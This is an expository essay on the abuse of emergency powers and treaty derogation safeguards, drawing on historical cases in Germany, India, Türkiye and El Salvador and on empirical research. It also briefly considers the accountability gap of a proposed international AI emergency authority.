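# Abuse of Emergency Powers, Derogation Safeguards, and a Global AI Emergency Authority

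## Emergency powers and derogation: the basic rules

A state of emergency is a legal condition in which a government gains powers it does not normally have. A government may declare one in response to a war, an insurrection, a terrorist campaign or an epidemic. The powers vary by country, but they commonly include detention without trial, border closures and limits on public gatherings.

Legal systems allow states of emergency because ordinary law can be too slow for a crisis. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), a digest of case law by the Court's registry, includes the argument that a state fighting for its survival would be defenceless if it had to attach every safeguard to every measure from the first day.

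Governments also abuse the permission. A committee of the International Law Association (2020), a learned society of international lawyers, wrote that history is full of governments that invoked an emergency to remake the political system undemocratically, purge their enemies, stifle dissent or single out particular groups. The main worry is entrenchment, in which leaders use their office to make themselves harder to remove. An emergency makes this easier because the new powers often restrict the judges, journalists and protesters who would otherwise obstruct it.

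A reviewer can't learn much from a formal declaration alone. In the 1980s the same association sorted emergencies by whether a real crisis existed and whether the government had declared an emergency. A "good" formal emergency has both a real crisis and a declaration, while a "bad" one has only the declaration. In a "classic" undeclared emergency, the government responds to a real crisis with exceptional measures but doesn't declare an emergency. An "institutionalized" emergency is easy to miss because the government lifts the declaration while moving the emergency provisions into ordinary law, so the powers outlive the crisis.

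The main international limits on emergency powers are in Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a worldwide treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which covers the member states of the Council of Europe. Both articles permit derogation, which means that a state may temporarily suspend some of its duties under the treaty if it meets the treaty's conditions.

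### Limitation and derogation: a ban on gatherings

A government that wants to stop large gatherings while an infectious disease is spreading can do so without declaring an emergency. Article 21 of the ICCPR protects peaceful assembly but permits restrictions that have a basis in law and are necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes, including public health. A restriction like this, which the treaty allows at any time, is called a limitation.

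The Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the ICCPR, addressed almost exactly this case in General Comment 37 (2020). An outbreak that makes gatherings dangerous may exceptionally justify restrictions. The authorities must justify them, choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and should consider the particular assembly and the people in it. Blanket restrictions are "presumptively disproportionate". Under these rules, a government could probably cap attendance in the affected city for three weeks.

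If the state instead derogates, it suspends its duty to respect the right of assembly for as long as the crisis lasts. It must then justify the ban under Article 4 rather than Article 21, starting by showing that the epidemic threatens the life of the nation.

The Human Rights Committee wants governments to use limitations rather than derogating whenever limitations are enough. In *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), it considered natural catastrophes, violent mass demonstrations and major industrial accidents, and concluded that ordinary restrictions on movement and assembly are generally enough. When they are, a derogation isn't strictly required and is therefore unlawful. The European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg Court) applies a similar preference by first examining whether the measure was acceptable under the ordinary articles, and turning to the derogation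 only if it was not.

Governments disagree about whether to derogate in an emergency. Jovičić (2020), in *COVID-19 restrictions on human rights in the light of the case-law*, counted ten European states that notified derogations over the pandemic in March and April 2020, including Latvia, Estonia, Serbia and San Marino. Others passed emergency legislation without derogating.

When the UN was drafting Article 4 in 1950, Chile's delegate objected that derogation was unnecessary because the exceptions for national security and public order elsewhere in the treaty were already sufficient, and said Chile would vote against the article. Britain answered two years later that those exceptions suited peacetime and were plainly inadequate in a public emergency. Chile seems to have been right about gatherings. Jovičić sees no need to derogate from a right that has its own limitation clause, although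 several of the states on the pandemic list did so. Chile's argument is weaker for detention, because the ECHR's right to liberty has no such clause. Derogations before the pandemic mostly concerned that right.

A non-derogable right is one that a treaty forbids states to suspend even in an emergency, but states may still be able to limit it. For example, freedom of religion is non-derogable under the ICCPR, but a state may restrict public worship to protect public safety or health, whether or not there is an emergency, if it meets the ordinary conditions for limiting the right.

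### What the two articles have in common

Article 4 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (Centre for International Law, 1966) is worded much like Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

| Element | Article 4 ICCPR | Article 15 ECHR |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Public emergency threatening the life of the nation | War, or another public emergency threatening the life of the nation |
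| Official proclamation | Yes | Not in the text |
| Strict necessity | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency with other international law | Yes | Yes |
| Non-discrimination rule | Race, colour, sex, language, religion, social origin | Not in the text |
| Non-derogable rights | Seven articles, one of them only in part | Four articles, one of them only in part; later protocols add more |
| Notification | Immediately, to the other parties through the UN Secretary-General; again when the derogation ends | To the Secretary General of the Council of Europe; again when the measures end |

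The threshold test is whether a crisis is grave enough to allow derogation. Even when it is, strict necessity requires that each emergency measure go no further than the situation strictly requires. The Human Rights Committee applies this rule to the emergency's duration, territory and subject matter, and also to every individual measure. For example, a government facing an armed uprising in one province might validly derogate from the right of assembly, but it would still have to explain why it broke up a trade union meeting at the other end of the country.

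The condition about other international law stops a state from using one treaty to escape another. Because the treaties have nearly identical derogation articles with slightly different conditions, it can also make a condition in one treaty relevant to a derogation from another. In *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993), two terrorism suspects argued that the British derogation from the ECHR was invalid because the government had never officially proclaimed an emergency, as the ICCPR requires, and was therefore in breach of its other obligations. The Court declined to give an authoritative definition of "officially proclaimed", but it checked whether the argument had a plausible basis and decided that the Home Secretary's statement to the House of Commons was good enough.

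The Human Rights Committee treats proclamation as essential to the rule of law. A state that proclaims an emergency must follow its own constitution and laws, which usually determine who may proclaim one and when.

The non-discrimination rule in Article 4 of the ICCPR omits political opinion from the forbidden grounds of distinction, although Article 2, which governs normal times, includes it. A ruler who suspends rights only for the opposition therefore doesn't breach this clause, though he would have great trouble showing that the emergency strictly required it. The rule is also limited to discrimination "solely on the ground of" race or another listed characteristic. The European Court of Human Rights examines unjustifiable discrimination as part of strict necessity. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), it ruled against the British government, which had taken power to detain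 foreign terrorism suspects but not British ones.

Notification is a derogating state's formal notice telling the other treaty parties what it has suspended and why. In 1950 Uruguay's delegate saw this as a new principle in international law, under which a state would answer to other states for suspending the rights of people under its own rule.

### Where the clauses came from

The UN Commission on Human Rights, a body of government delegates, began work on an international bill of rights in 1947, according to the United Nations' *Draft International Covenants on Human Rights* (1955). European states signed their own convention in 1950, sixteen years before the General Assembly adopted the ICCPR, and based its Article 15 on the UN's unfinished draft.

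In May 1950 the UN draft still allowed derogation in war or any other public emergency "threatening the interests of the people". The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary record of the 195th meeting* (1950) includes a warning by a representative of the Co-ordinating Board of Jewish Organizations that history was full of abuses of this privilege. France's delegate found the draft's phrase much too vague. Lebanon's delegate proposed limiting measures to what "the exigencies of the situation" dictated, and both treaties now contain a rule in nearly those words.

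Two years later, the UN Commission on Human Rights debated the decisive changes to the UN text, as recorded in *Commission on Human Rights, 8th session* (1952). Britain proposed the phrase "threatening the life of the nation" because it considered the existing text open to abuse. Several delegates disliked the phrase. Chile's delegate doubted that the life of a nation was a concept known to law, but noted that it was usefully distinct from the life of the government or the state. Uruguay's delegate preferred the word "people", partly because a flood or an earthquake might strike only a section of the population.

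Britain's amendment would also have dropped the requirement to proclaim an emergency officially. France and Lebanon objected that the treaty would lose a protection, because in many countries the law strictly controlled when the authorities could proclaim an emergency. The final text has both the British phrase and the proclamation requirement. Britain gave up the word "war", which Chile, the United States and the Soviet Union thought out of place in such a treaty. War therefore appears in Article 15 of the European Convention but not in Article 4 of the Covenant. Much of the British wording of 1952 matches the European article of 1950, so the borrowing seems to have gone in both directions.

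The American Convention on Human Rights has a similar derogation clause, Article 27, but the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has none. The International Law Association notes that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which interprets the Charter, holds that governments therefore may not suspend Charter rights at all, even in an emergency.

### Who supervises

The states parties to the ICCPR elect the Human Rights Committee's eighteen members by secret ballot for four-year terms. No two members may come from the same country, and they serve as individuals rather than as delegates. *Giving Meaning and Effect to Human Rights* describes the Committee's three principal activities as examining reports from states, deciding complaints from individuals, and writing general comments, which interpret particular articles. Individuals can complain only about a state that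 has joined a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol, as a majority of the ICCPR's parties have.

The Human Rights Committee calls its decisions on complaints "Views". In *General Comment No. 33 on Obligations of States Parties* (2009), it conceded that it is not, as such, a judicial body. But it described its Views as an "authoritative determination" by the body responsible, under the treaty itself, for interpreting the treaty, and argued that states have a good-faith duty to cooperate with the Committee. This is the Committee's account of its own authority, and some governments have rejected its Views in whole or in part. The Committee can then keep talking to them and publish the refusal, but it cannot force them to comply.

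Judgments of the Strasbourg Court bind the states they concern, but the Court leaves national authorities a margin of appreciation, or room for judgment, which is wide in emergencies. It reasons that a government in daily contact with a crisis is better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists and what measures it requires. The Court keeps the final say on whether those measures went too far.

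On paper the Committee is the weaker of the two, but the International Law Association found in 2020 that the Committee had never accepted a derogation in an individual complaint. In most of the cases about derogable rights, however, the government had failed to explain why it needed the measure, so they don't show how the Committee would treat a well-argued derogation.

### Why an international authority is a separate problem

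Every duty described so far falls on states. The ICCPR places obligations on "each State Party", towards people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and the Committee hears complaints only against states. During the drafting, India's delegate argued that the treaty should be between the states parties and the United Nations as a whole. The UN Commission on Human Rights disagreed, and she withdrew the amendment that depended on that view. Eleanor Roosevelt, for the United States, held that the obligations applied only to contracting states.

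This matters for an AI emergency authority, a proposed international body (or a new power for an existing one) that could declare an AI emergency and order or recommend measures. If such an authority ordered several governments to shut down data centres and cut off network access, each government that obeyed would remain answerable, under the treaties it had joined, for what it did to people under its jurisdiction. The authority itself would not be a party to those treaties, so it would have no obligations under them to derogate from and no notice to file, and neither the Committee nor the Court could hear a complaint against it. The threshold test also fits badly, because it requires a threat to the life of the nation and an international body has no nation. The authority's limits would have to come from its founding document or from other rules of international law.

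### The decisions in order

Anyone who drafts an emergency power, or judges whether a government is abusing one, has to settle the following questions. They are in this order because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary. For instance, if no qualifying emergency exists, it doesn't matter whether the measures were strictly necessary.

1. Whether to write emergency powers into law at all, given how rulers have used them to stay in office.
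2. Whether a public emergency exists, and who decides that it does.
3. What the government may do during it, and which rights it may not touch.
4. Whom the government must notify, and who supervises it.
5. How the emergency ends, including whether to use a sunset clause, a rule that a power lapses on a set date unless it is renewed.
6. What takes the place of the treaty conditions when an international organisation holds the power.
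7. What an AI emergency authority should be able to do, how someone could misuse it, and which safeguards to write in before it exists.

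## How rulers have used emergencies to stay in power

Adolf Hitler, Indira Gandhi, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Nayib Bukele all came to office lawfully before their emergencies began, and each emergency used a power already in the country's constitution. The crises behind them ranged from a coup attempt in Turkey to little more than Gandhi's legal trouble in India. Gandhi left office after losing an election, while Bukele's emergency is still in force.

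### Germany, 1933

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take the measures needed to restore public safety and order when they were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free expression and assembly. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign his measures, and he had to revoke any that the Reichstag, the elected house of parliament, demanded he revoke.

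In July 1930 the government imposed its budget by decree, and the Reichstag demanded its repeal. President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version of the decree. From then on, deputies who voted down a decree could expect to face an early election, and rule by decree became normal. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg signed about sixty emergency decrees. Hitler inherited this practice when Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933, with an election set for 5 March.

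On 27 February 1933 a fire gutted the Reichstag chamber. Police caught Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutch former communist, inside the building. The government announced that the fire was the signal for a communist uprising, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree. Issued under Article 48 as a defence against communist violence, the decree suspended "until further notice" all seven rights that the article allowed the president to suspend, and it gave detainees no right to see a judge.

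The decree was a response to arson, but it also allowed the national government to take over the powers of the German states. Within two weeks the Nazis had used it to put their own commissioners in charge of states they didn't control, including Bavaria. Police arrested roughly 4,000 communists in the first days, and at the end of July the authorities were holding about 27,000 people in "protective custody". The government shut down the communist and Social Democratic press. Police later used the decree against church groups as well, although it was supposed to be aimed at communists.

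The election went ahead on schedule. The Nazis won 44% of the vote and needed their nationalist allies for a majority. The Communists won 81 seats, but their deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad, and none of them took their seats.

Hitler then needed a two-thirds majority for the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, even ones that departed from the constitution. The Reichstag passed it on 23 March by 444 votes to 94. Those 444 votes would have been enough even with the arrested deputies present, since they were slightly more than two-thirds of the full house of 647. Intimidation of the other deputies probably mattered more than the arrests. The Catholic Centre Party, which had enough votes to block the act in a full house, voted for it in a hall lined with Nazi stormtroopers.

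The courts kept some independence for a little longer. In December 1933 the supreme court convicted van der Lubbe but acquitted the four communists on trial with him, so no party member was convicted of the alleged communist plot. Hitler responded by setting up a People's Court for treason cases. A law of April 1933 had already allowed the government to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome officials, including judges, and a July law had made the Nazis the only legal party.

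The last change to the rules on holding office came in August 1934, when the cabinet passed a law merging the presidency with the chancellorship, although the Enabling Act had expressly left the president's powers alone. President Hindenburg died the next day. The Fire Decree stayed in force until 1945. *When Democracy Breaks*, a collection of studies of democratic collapse, counts Germany among the countries where democracy returned only after an outside power had defeated them and installed a new structure.

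### India, 1975–77

Indira Gandhi's emergency began with a court case about her seat in parliament. On 12 June 1975 a judge of the Allahabad High Court found that she had broken election law in her 1971 campaign, cancelled her election and barred her from elected office for six years. The Supreme Court let her remain prime minister while she appealed. Opposition leaders demanded her resignation, and on 25 June one of them, Jayaprakash Narayan, told a rally in Delhi that soldiers and police should refuse illegal orders.

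That night the president signed a proclamation under Article 352 of the constitution, which then allowed an emergency over "internal disturbance". Gandhi told her cabinet the next morning. By then officials had cut the electricity to many Delhi newspapers, and censorship began within hours.

An official inquiry led by J. C. Shah, a former chief justice, later found that the government had held 34,988 people under its preventive detention law and arrested another 75,818 under emergency defence regulations, about 110,000 in all. The detainees included Narayan, other opposition leaders and many members of parliament.

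With opponents in jail, parliament changed the law to suit the prime minister. One constitutional amendment barred courts from reviewing an emergency proclamation. Another, which took effect the day before the Supreme Court was due to hear her appeal, barred courts from reviewing a prime minister's election. Parliament also retroactively rewrote the election offences. The Supreme Court struck down the clause protecting her election but upheld the election under the rewritten offences.

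In April 1976, India's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that detainees could not challenge unlawful detention while the emergency order suspended the right to go to court. Several high courts had held that they could. The government transferred high court judges around the country, and in January 1977 it passed over the dissenting judge, H. R. Khanna, for chief justice. He resigned.

The term of India's Parliament should have ended in March 1976, but Parliament extended it by a year, and then by another. Indira Gandhi's government used the time for purposes unrelated to any disturbance, including slum clearance and a campaign that sterilised more than eight million people in a single year, many of them under pressure or by force.

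In January 1977, Gandhi called an election. She lost it, along with her own seat, and the emergency ended in March. Her successors reversed most of the constitutional changes. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparative study notes that they removed the limit on judicial review of emergency declarations. Voters were able to undo this entrenchment because Gandhi gave them the chance. Why she did so is still disputed, and people drafting a constitution should not count on it happening again.

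### Türkiye, 2016–18

The crisis in Türkiye was real. On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the army tried to seize power, bombed parliament and killed about 250 people. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States. The next day, before the government had declared a state of emergency, the body that supervises the judiciary suspended 2,745 judges. It seems unlikely that anyone could have investigated that many judges overnight, so someone had presumably drawn up the list earlier.

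Turkey's government declared a state of emergency on 20 July 2016 under Article 120 of the constitution, and parliament extended it seven times, by three months each time. The cabinet, meeting under President Erdoğan, could issue decrees with the force of law on matters the emergency made necessary, but some decrees covered subjects unrelated to the coup attempt, such as winter tyres. In the 1990s the Constitutional Court had been willing to check whether a decree concerned the emergency, but in October 2016 it decided that it had no power to do so. Police had arrested two of the court's members after the coup attempt.

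Erdoğan's government jailed more than 40,000 people on accusations of plotting the coup, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups, according to *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), a Good Authority article by the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney. The purge reached the civil service, the courts and the universities. The government also closed media outlets and removed elected local officials, mostly in Kurdish areas, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. The leaders of the main pro-Kurdish party, which had nothing to do with the coup attempt, went to prison in November 2016. The Strasbourg Court later ruled against Türkiye over several detentions from this period.

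The largest change came in April 2017, when Turkish voters, still under emergency rule, approved constitutional amendments by 51.4% to 48.6%. The amendments abolished the office of prime minister and gave the president command of the executive and a permanent power to issue decrees. Presidents were still limited to two five-year terms, but election officials accepted that the term Erdoğan won in 2014 did not count under the new system, so he could run in 2018 and again in 2023. He brought the 2018 election forward by more than a year and won it while the emergency was still in force. The emergency ended the following month, but the amended constitution let him continue to rule by decree.

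### El Salvador since March 2022

El Salvador's gangs had killed people on a vast scale for decades. In late March 2022, more than 80 people were killed in a few days, and on 27 March the Legislative Assembly approved a state of exception, the country's term for an emergency. Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea prórroga el régimen de excepción una vez más* (2026) lists the suspended guarantees as the right to a defence, the privacy of correspondence, and the limit on how long someone can be detained before seeing a judge. That limit rose from three days to fifteen.

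By September 2026 the authorities had detained at least 93,162 people in a country of about six million, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). Human rights groups had recorded 570 deaths in custody. La Prensa reports that, according to the complaints, most of the bodies showed signs of violence. But ABC News' *El Salvador's ruling party clears the way for Bukele's 3rd term* (2026), also citing human rights groups, attributes most of the deaths to health problems and some to violence.

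El Salvador's emergency is popular because the country is much safer. The government counted 82 homicides in 2025, against 6,656 in 2015. Most of that fall came before the emergency began in 2022, as homicides were already down to about 1,150 in 2021, but they have fallen by more than 90% since then.

Bukele gained a legal route to a longer presidency before the emergency began. In May 2021 his party, Nuevas Ideas, used its new supermajority to remove the attorney general and the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Colón and Ramazzini (2026), in *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition*, call the removal of the judges illegal. That September, the replacement judges ruled that a president could serve a second consecutive term, although the constitution had barred consecutive re-election. The emergency gave Bukele the popularity he needed, and he won re-election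 in February 2024 with nearly 85% of the valid votes.

The assembly also changed the electoral system in 2023, cutting its own seats from 84 to 60 and the number of municipalities from 262 to 44, which left opposition parties with only a few offices. The state has refused to pay those parties their public campaign funding, as Colón and Ramazzini report, and a ruling-party insider now chairs the electoral tribunal. The assembly had already restricted the press in April 2022 by making it a crime to reproduce certain gang messages, punishable by up to fifteen years in prison. *El Faro*, the investigative outlet that published Colón and Ramazzini's article, moved its legal base to Costa Rica a year later.

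In July 2025, with the emergency in its fourth year, El Salvador's assembly passed an amendment that allowed indefinite re-election, lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and abolished the second round of voting, according to Europa Press' *Bukele se presenta a las elecciones de 2027* (2026). The amendment also moved the next presidential election from 2029 to 2027. Bukele registered as a candidate on 19 November 2026 for the election on 28 February 2027. He has defended the change by arguing that 90% of developed countries allow indefinite re-election of their head of government. Most of those countries, though, have parliamentary systems, in which the legislature can dismiss the head of government at any time. The Salvadoran assembly, where three of the sixty members belong to the opposition, provides no comparable check on the president.

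The renewals have become automatic. Each lasts about thirty days and requires the assembly's approval. On 24 November 2026 the assembly approved the 57th renewal, which runs to 27 December. In September it voted 57 to 3, without debate, for a decree that cited continuing drug trafficking and attempts to recruit young people into gangs. News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026) reported that the October decree was meant to preserve security gains. If both reasons justify renewal, the government can extend the emergency whether crime continues or stops.

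### False emergencies and real ones

India comes closest to a false emergency. It had strikes, protests and high inflation, but the Shah inquiry found no breakdown of public order that called for new powers, and the timing suggests that the court judgment against Indira Gandhi prompted the declaration. In Germany, the Reichstag fire was real, but nobody has produced good evidence of the uprising it supposedly signaled. Türkiye had a coup attempt and El Salvador had a wave of murders, and both governments exploited them.

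A reviewer who asked only whether the crisis was real would therefore have approved Türkiye's state of emergency, and probably El Salvador's too, at least in 2022. Both governments abused their emergency powers through how they used them and how long they kept them. South Korea's short-lived martial law of December 2024 is a more recent example of a declaration made without a crisis serious enough to justify it.

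A leader can also get the same powers without declaring an emergency. In 2000, Venezuela's legislature passed an enabling law that gave Hugo Chávez much of its lawmaking power, and he used it to issue 49 decrees. The Israel Democracy Institute treats measures like this as functionally equivalent to emergency powers. They correspond to the undeclared emergencies that the International Law Association described in the 1980s. A reviewer who collects only formal proclamations will miss them.

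### Warning signs a reviewer can check

The signs below recur in the four histories. All of them leave public traces, so a reviewer doesn't have to guess at anyone's motives.

| Warning sign | What to check | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Measures unrelated to the stated threat | Each decree against the reasons given in the declaration | Takeover of the states in Germany; sterilisation in India; winter tyres in Türkiye |
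| Removal or bypassing of judges | Dismissals, transfers, new courts and limits on review, including those before the declaration | All four |
| Missing legislators | How many opposition members are in prison or unable to sit | Germany, India, Türkiye |
| Pressure on the press | Closures, censorship and new speech offences | All four |
| A changed election date | Postponed elections, and early ones under emergency rule | Postponed in India; early in Türkiye and El Salvador |
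| Constitutional change under emergency rule | Whether opponents could campaign, and whether the change outlives the emergency | All four |
| New rules on who may hold office | Whether the current leader benefits | All four |
| Routine renewal | Whether successive decrees contain new evidence, and whether anyone debated them | Türkiye, El Salvador |

Among these cases, only India postponed an election, which is the sign of abuse most people expect. Germany kept to its date, and Erdoğan and Bukele brought theirs forward. An early election can suit a ruler better than a late one if the opposition can't campaign properly or the ruler is at peak popularity. Postponement can also be innocent. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020), a risk assessment from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, does not count a postponed election as a danger sign in itself, because holding a vote safely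 can take time.

Several of that assessment's nine criteria are close to the ones above: limits on the media, electoral freedom, the legislature and the courts. It adds some that a reviewer should borrow, such as discriminatory measures, arbitrary enforcement, suspension of non-derogable rights, and new executive power with no sunset clause or oversight. It leaves out constitutional amendments and changes to term limits, probably because the researchers were looking at the first weeks of a crisis. The constitutional change came after nine months in Türkiye and after more than three years in El Salvador, so one review at the start of an emergency isn't enough.

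Lührmann and colleagues rated 48 countries at high risk and 34 at medium risk in April 2020, but found 47 whose emergency measures were unlikely to do lasting damage. The four histories are all cases of abuse, so they don't show how often the signs in the table also appear in emergencies that end well. A single sign is therefore a reason to ask the government for an explanation. Several together are much harder to explain innocently, especially if one of them changes who may hold office.

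The Israel Democracy Institute's material has the same limitation. It summarises Dagan and Benvenisty (2026), *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, which compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Türkiye. The study includes only countries that had been stable democracies and later declined, so it can trace how emergencies contributed to decline but can't measure how often they do. Hungary is its clearest example of routine renewal. From 2015, Viktor Orbán's government kept the country under one emergency after another, over migration, then the pandemic, then the war in Ukraine, often using powers unrelated to the current crisis.

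### How often democracies decline under an emergency

Measuring how often rulers use emergencies to stay in power requires studying the emergencies they didn't abuse as well as those they did. States of emergency are common enough to make this possible. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) counts at least 137 countries that had one or more between 1985 and 2014.

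*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. It measured democratic health using scores from the Varieties of Democracy project, which asks thousands of country experts to rate things like the fairness of elections and the independence of courts. The scores showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. The study compared these cases with records of declared emergencies to test whether decline was more likely during an emergency, after adjusting for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

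Lührmann and Rooney estimate in their published paper that democracies are 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59% for the same number of countries and the same years. The estimate evidently depends on the method of analysis, but both versions find a substantial increase.

The percentage describes relative risk. If a democracy had a 4% chance of eroding over some period without an emergency, the published estimate would imply a 7% chance with one. So most democracies that declare an emergency don't erode. But in the 2019 analysis, 86% of the democracies whose decline coincided with an emergency eventually collapsed.

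### Whether the emergency causes the decline

The causation may run the other way, since a leader who is already weakening the courts has more reason to declare an emergency and less to fear from doing so. A violent insurgency could also cause both the emergency and the decline. Two of the four histories fit the reverse explanation rather well. Erdoğan's government had been tightening its control over judges and journalists for years before the coup attempt, and Bukele's party replaced the constitutional judges ten months before the killings of March 2022.

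The subtitle of Lührmann and Rooney's 2019 version describes emergencies as both a symptom and an accelerator of democratic decline. They compared an emergency to a fever, which may be a sign of serious illness and may also make it worse. They adjusted their statistics for poverty and inequality, which might both lead to more emergencies and weaken democracy. This removes some of the distortion, but they couldn't adjust for a leader's intention to stay in power, because nobody has a yearly measure of intentions. The 2020 version is worded somewhat more boldly, but it still concludes only that emergencies get around democratic processes in ways that "might inspire" decline.

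Leaders can provoke or exaggerate unrest, but they can't cause an earthquake, so comparing the two kinds of emergency helps show whether declarations themselves harm democracy. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* examined established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies over natural disasters had no association with democratic decline, while emergencies over domestic, man-made events did. If declaring an emergency were enough to cause decline, disaster declarations should show some effect too. The result suggests that political conflict causes much of the decline, or gives leaders a reason to use emergency powers against their opponents. Disaster powers may also be narrower, since flood relief, for example, rarely requires detaining people.

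Natural disasters can help rulers tighten their hold on power. Rafael Trujillo had just become president of the Dominican Republic in 1930 when a hurricane struck, and he used it to seize bank accounts, raise emergency taxes and impose martial law. He ruled for three decades. But he wasn't a democrat before the hurricane, and Peltz's finding concerns established democracies.

Peltz also found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. Here too, the correlation may not be causal, because countries with independent courts and active oppositions are stronger democracies in other ways. The case histories give the finding some support: in Germany, Türkiye and, most clearly, India, the government extended its power much further after judges declined to review its actions.

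Emergencies probably speed up democratic decline that is already under way, but there is much weaker evidence that they start a decline in a healthy democracy.

### How many emergencies break the country's own rules

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, asked a narrower question with a more checkable answer: did the government obey its own constitution? They assembled 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them unlawful, about one in seven. A declaration counted as unlawful in any of three situations:

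- The government had no constitutional right to declare the emergency, or declared it in the wrong way.
- It broke constitutional rules while the emergency was in force.
- It kept the emergency going past the constitution's time limit.

Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break the rules, and emergencies over political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those over natural disasters. In an analysis of 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, unlawful emergencies were also more common in countries in recession and in countries whose constitutions listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

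Bjørnskov and colleagues report in the journal version that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. Governments might bypass the extra approval because it annoys them. It seems at least as likely that each additional requirement gives governments another rule to break, so the same conduct is unlawful in a country with that requirement and lawful in one without it.

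For the same reason, the 115 unlawful cases are a poor count of abuses. They may include a government that missed a deadline during a flood without trying to entrench itself, and omit one that rewrote the constitution first. Orbán's government repeatedly amended Hungary's emergency provisions to widen its own powers, and Bukele's assembly votes on every extension. Compliance with national law is worth checking because it is relatively easy to check, but a ruler with a supermajority can meet almost any legal requirement.

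The pattern reversed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during COVID-19 were substantially more likely among democracies. The risk of unlawful conduct was also higher where the rule of law was better and where emergency provisions were more permissive. Democracies with a strong rule of law may have had more binding limits to overstep when they improvised lockdowns. If so, many of these violations would differ in kind from Gandhi's or Erdoğan's. A reviewer who finds a violation still has to ask whether it helped anyone stay in office.

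## Whether to write emergency powers into law

Hitler, Indira Gandhi, Erdoğan and Bukele all used emergency powers that were already in their countries' constitutions. Few countries have left such powers out, though these cases might seem a good reason to. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) found emergency provisions in about 90% of national constitutions. Only seventeen countries have ever dropped theirs, and all except Austria have since written new ones.

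A government may have emergency powers even if its constitution has no emergency clause, because a statute may grant them. *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (Horváth, 2025) found only two constitutions out of forty, those of Bosnia and Herzegovina and Monaco, with nothing about emergencies. But France's best-known emergency regime, the *état d'urgence*, comes from an act of parliament.

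A drafter has three options:

- **A special regime**, with powers that exist only while an emergency is in force.
- **Ordinary law**, such as the powers in public health and policing statutes.
- **No legal power**, with the public judging afterwards any official who broke the law to deal with a crisis.

### Whether law can control an emergency at all

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, thought that law could not govern a true emergency. He argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that legal rules presuppose a normal situation, which an extreme crisis destroys. Since nobody can list in advance every form a crisis might take, he concluded that "there exists no norm that is applicable to chaos" (quoted in Gross 2003, *Chaos and Rules*). Someone has to decide whether the situation is exceptional and how to respond, and for Schmitt that person is the sovereign.

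Alexander Hamilton had made a similar argument in the 1780s. He thought it unwise to put constitutional limits on the power to protect a nation, because the dangers it faces are infinite. Article 16 of the French constitution comes close to this view. It lets the president take whatever measures a grave crisis requires and decide how long to keep them. Charles de Gaulle used it in 1961 against a military revolt in Algeria and kept it in force for months after the revolt failed.

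Schmitt was right that drafters can't foresee every crisis, but they can still require parliament to approve a declaration of emergency, or keep the courts open, whatever the crisis. Even in wartime, Germany's present constitution allows the authorities to detain someone without a judicial hearing for at most four days, and forbids them to impair the work of the Constitutional Court. A ruler could ignore such limits only by openly breaking the law, which would give soldiers and officials a legal reason to refuse his orders.

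The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended a milder position in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argued that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency because it has better information and can act faster. Judges can panic too, and during a crisis they are poorly placed to tell necessary measures from excessive ones.

Vermeule (2009), in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, went further and argued that deference is inevitable. American law contains "black holes", where the executive is exempt from legal constraints, and "grey holes", where the constraints exist mainly on paper. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, a critique of the article, describes how judges create grey holes in a crisis by applying flexible standards such as "reasonableness" so leniently that agencies can do almost anything. Vermeule considers it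 utopian to try to remove these holes.

The main objection to deference is that abuse followed it in Germany, India and Türkiye. Posner and Vermeule could reply that they were writing about the United States, where elections and a free press still restrain a president even when the courts defer. But an emergency can weaken those restraints too, and a drafter can't know how strong they will be in thirty years.

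Dyzenhaus insists in *The Constitution of Law* that legality must govern emergencies throughout. By legality, he means that the executive must respect the principles of the rule of law even when a statute authorises its actions, and that judges should read emergency statutes in light of those principles.

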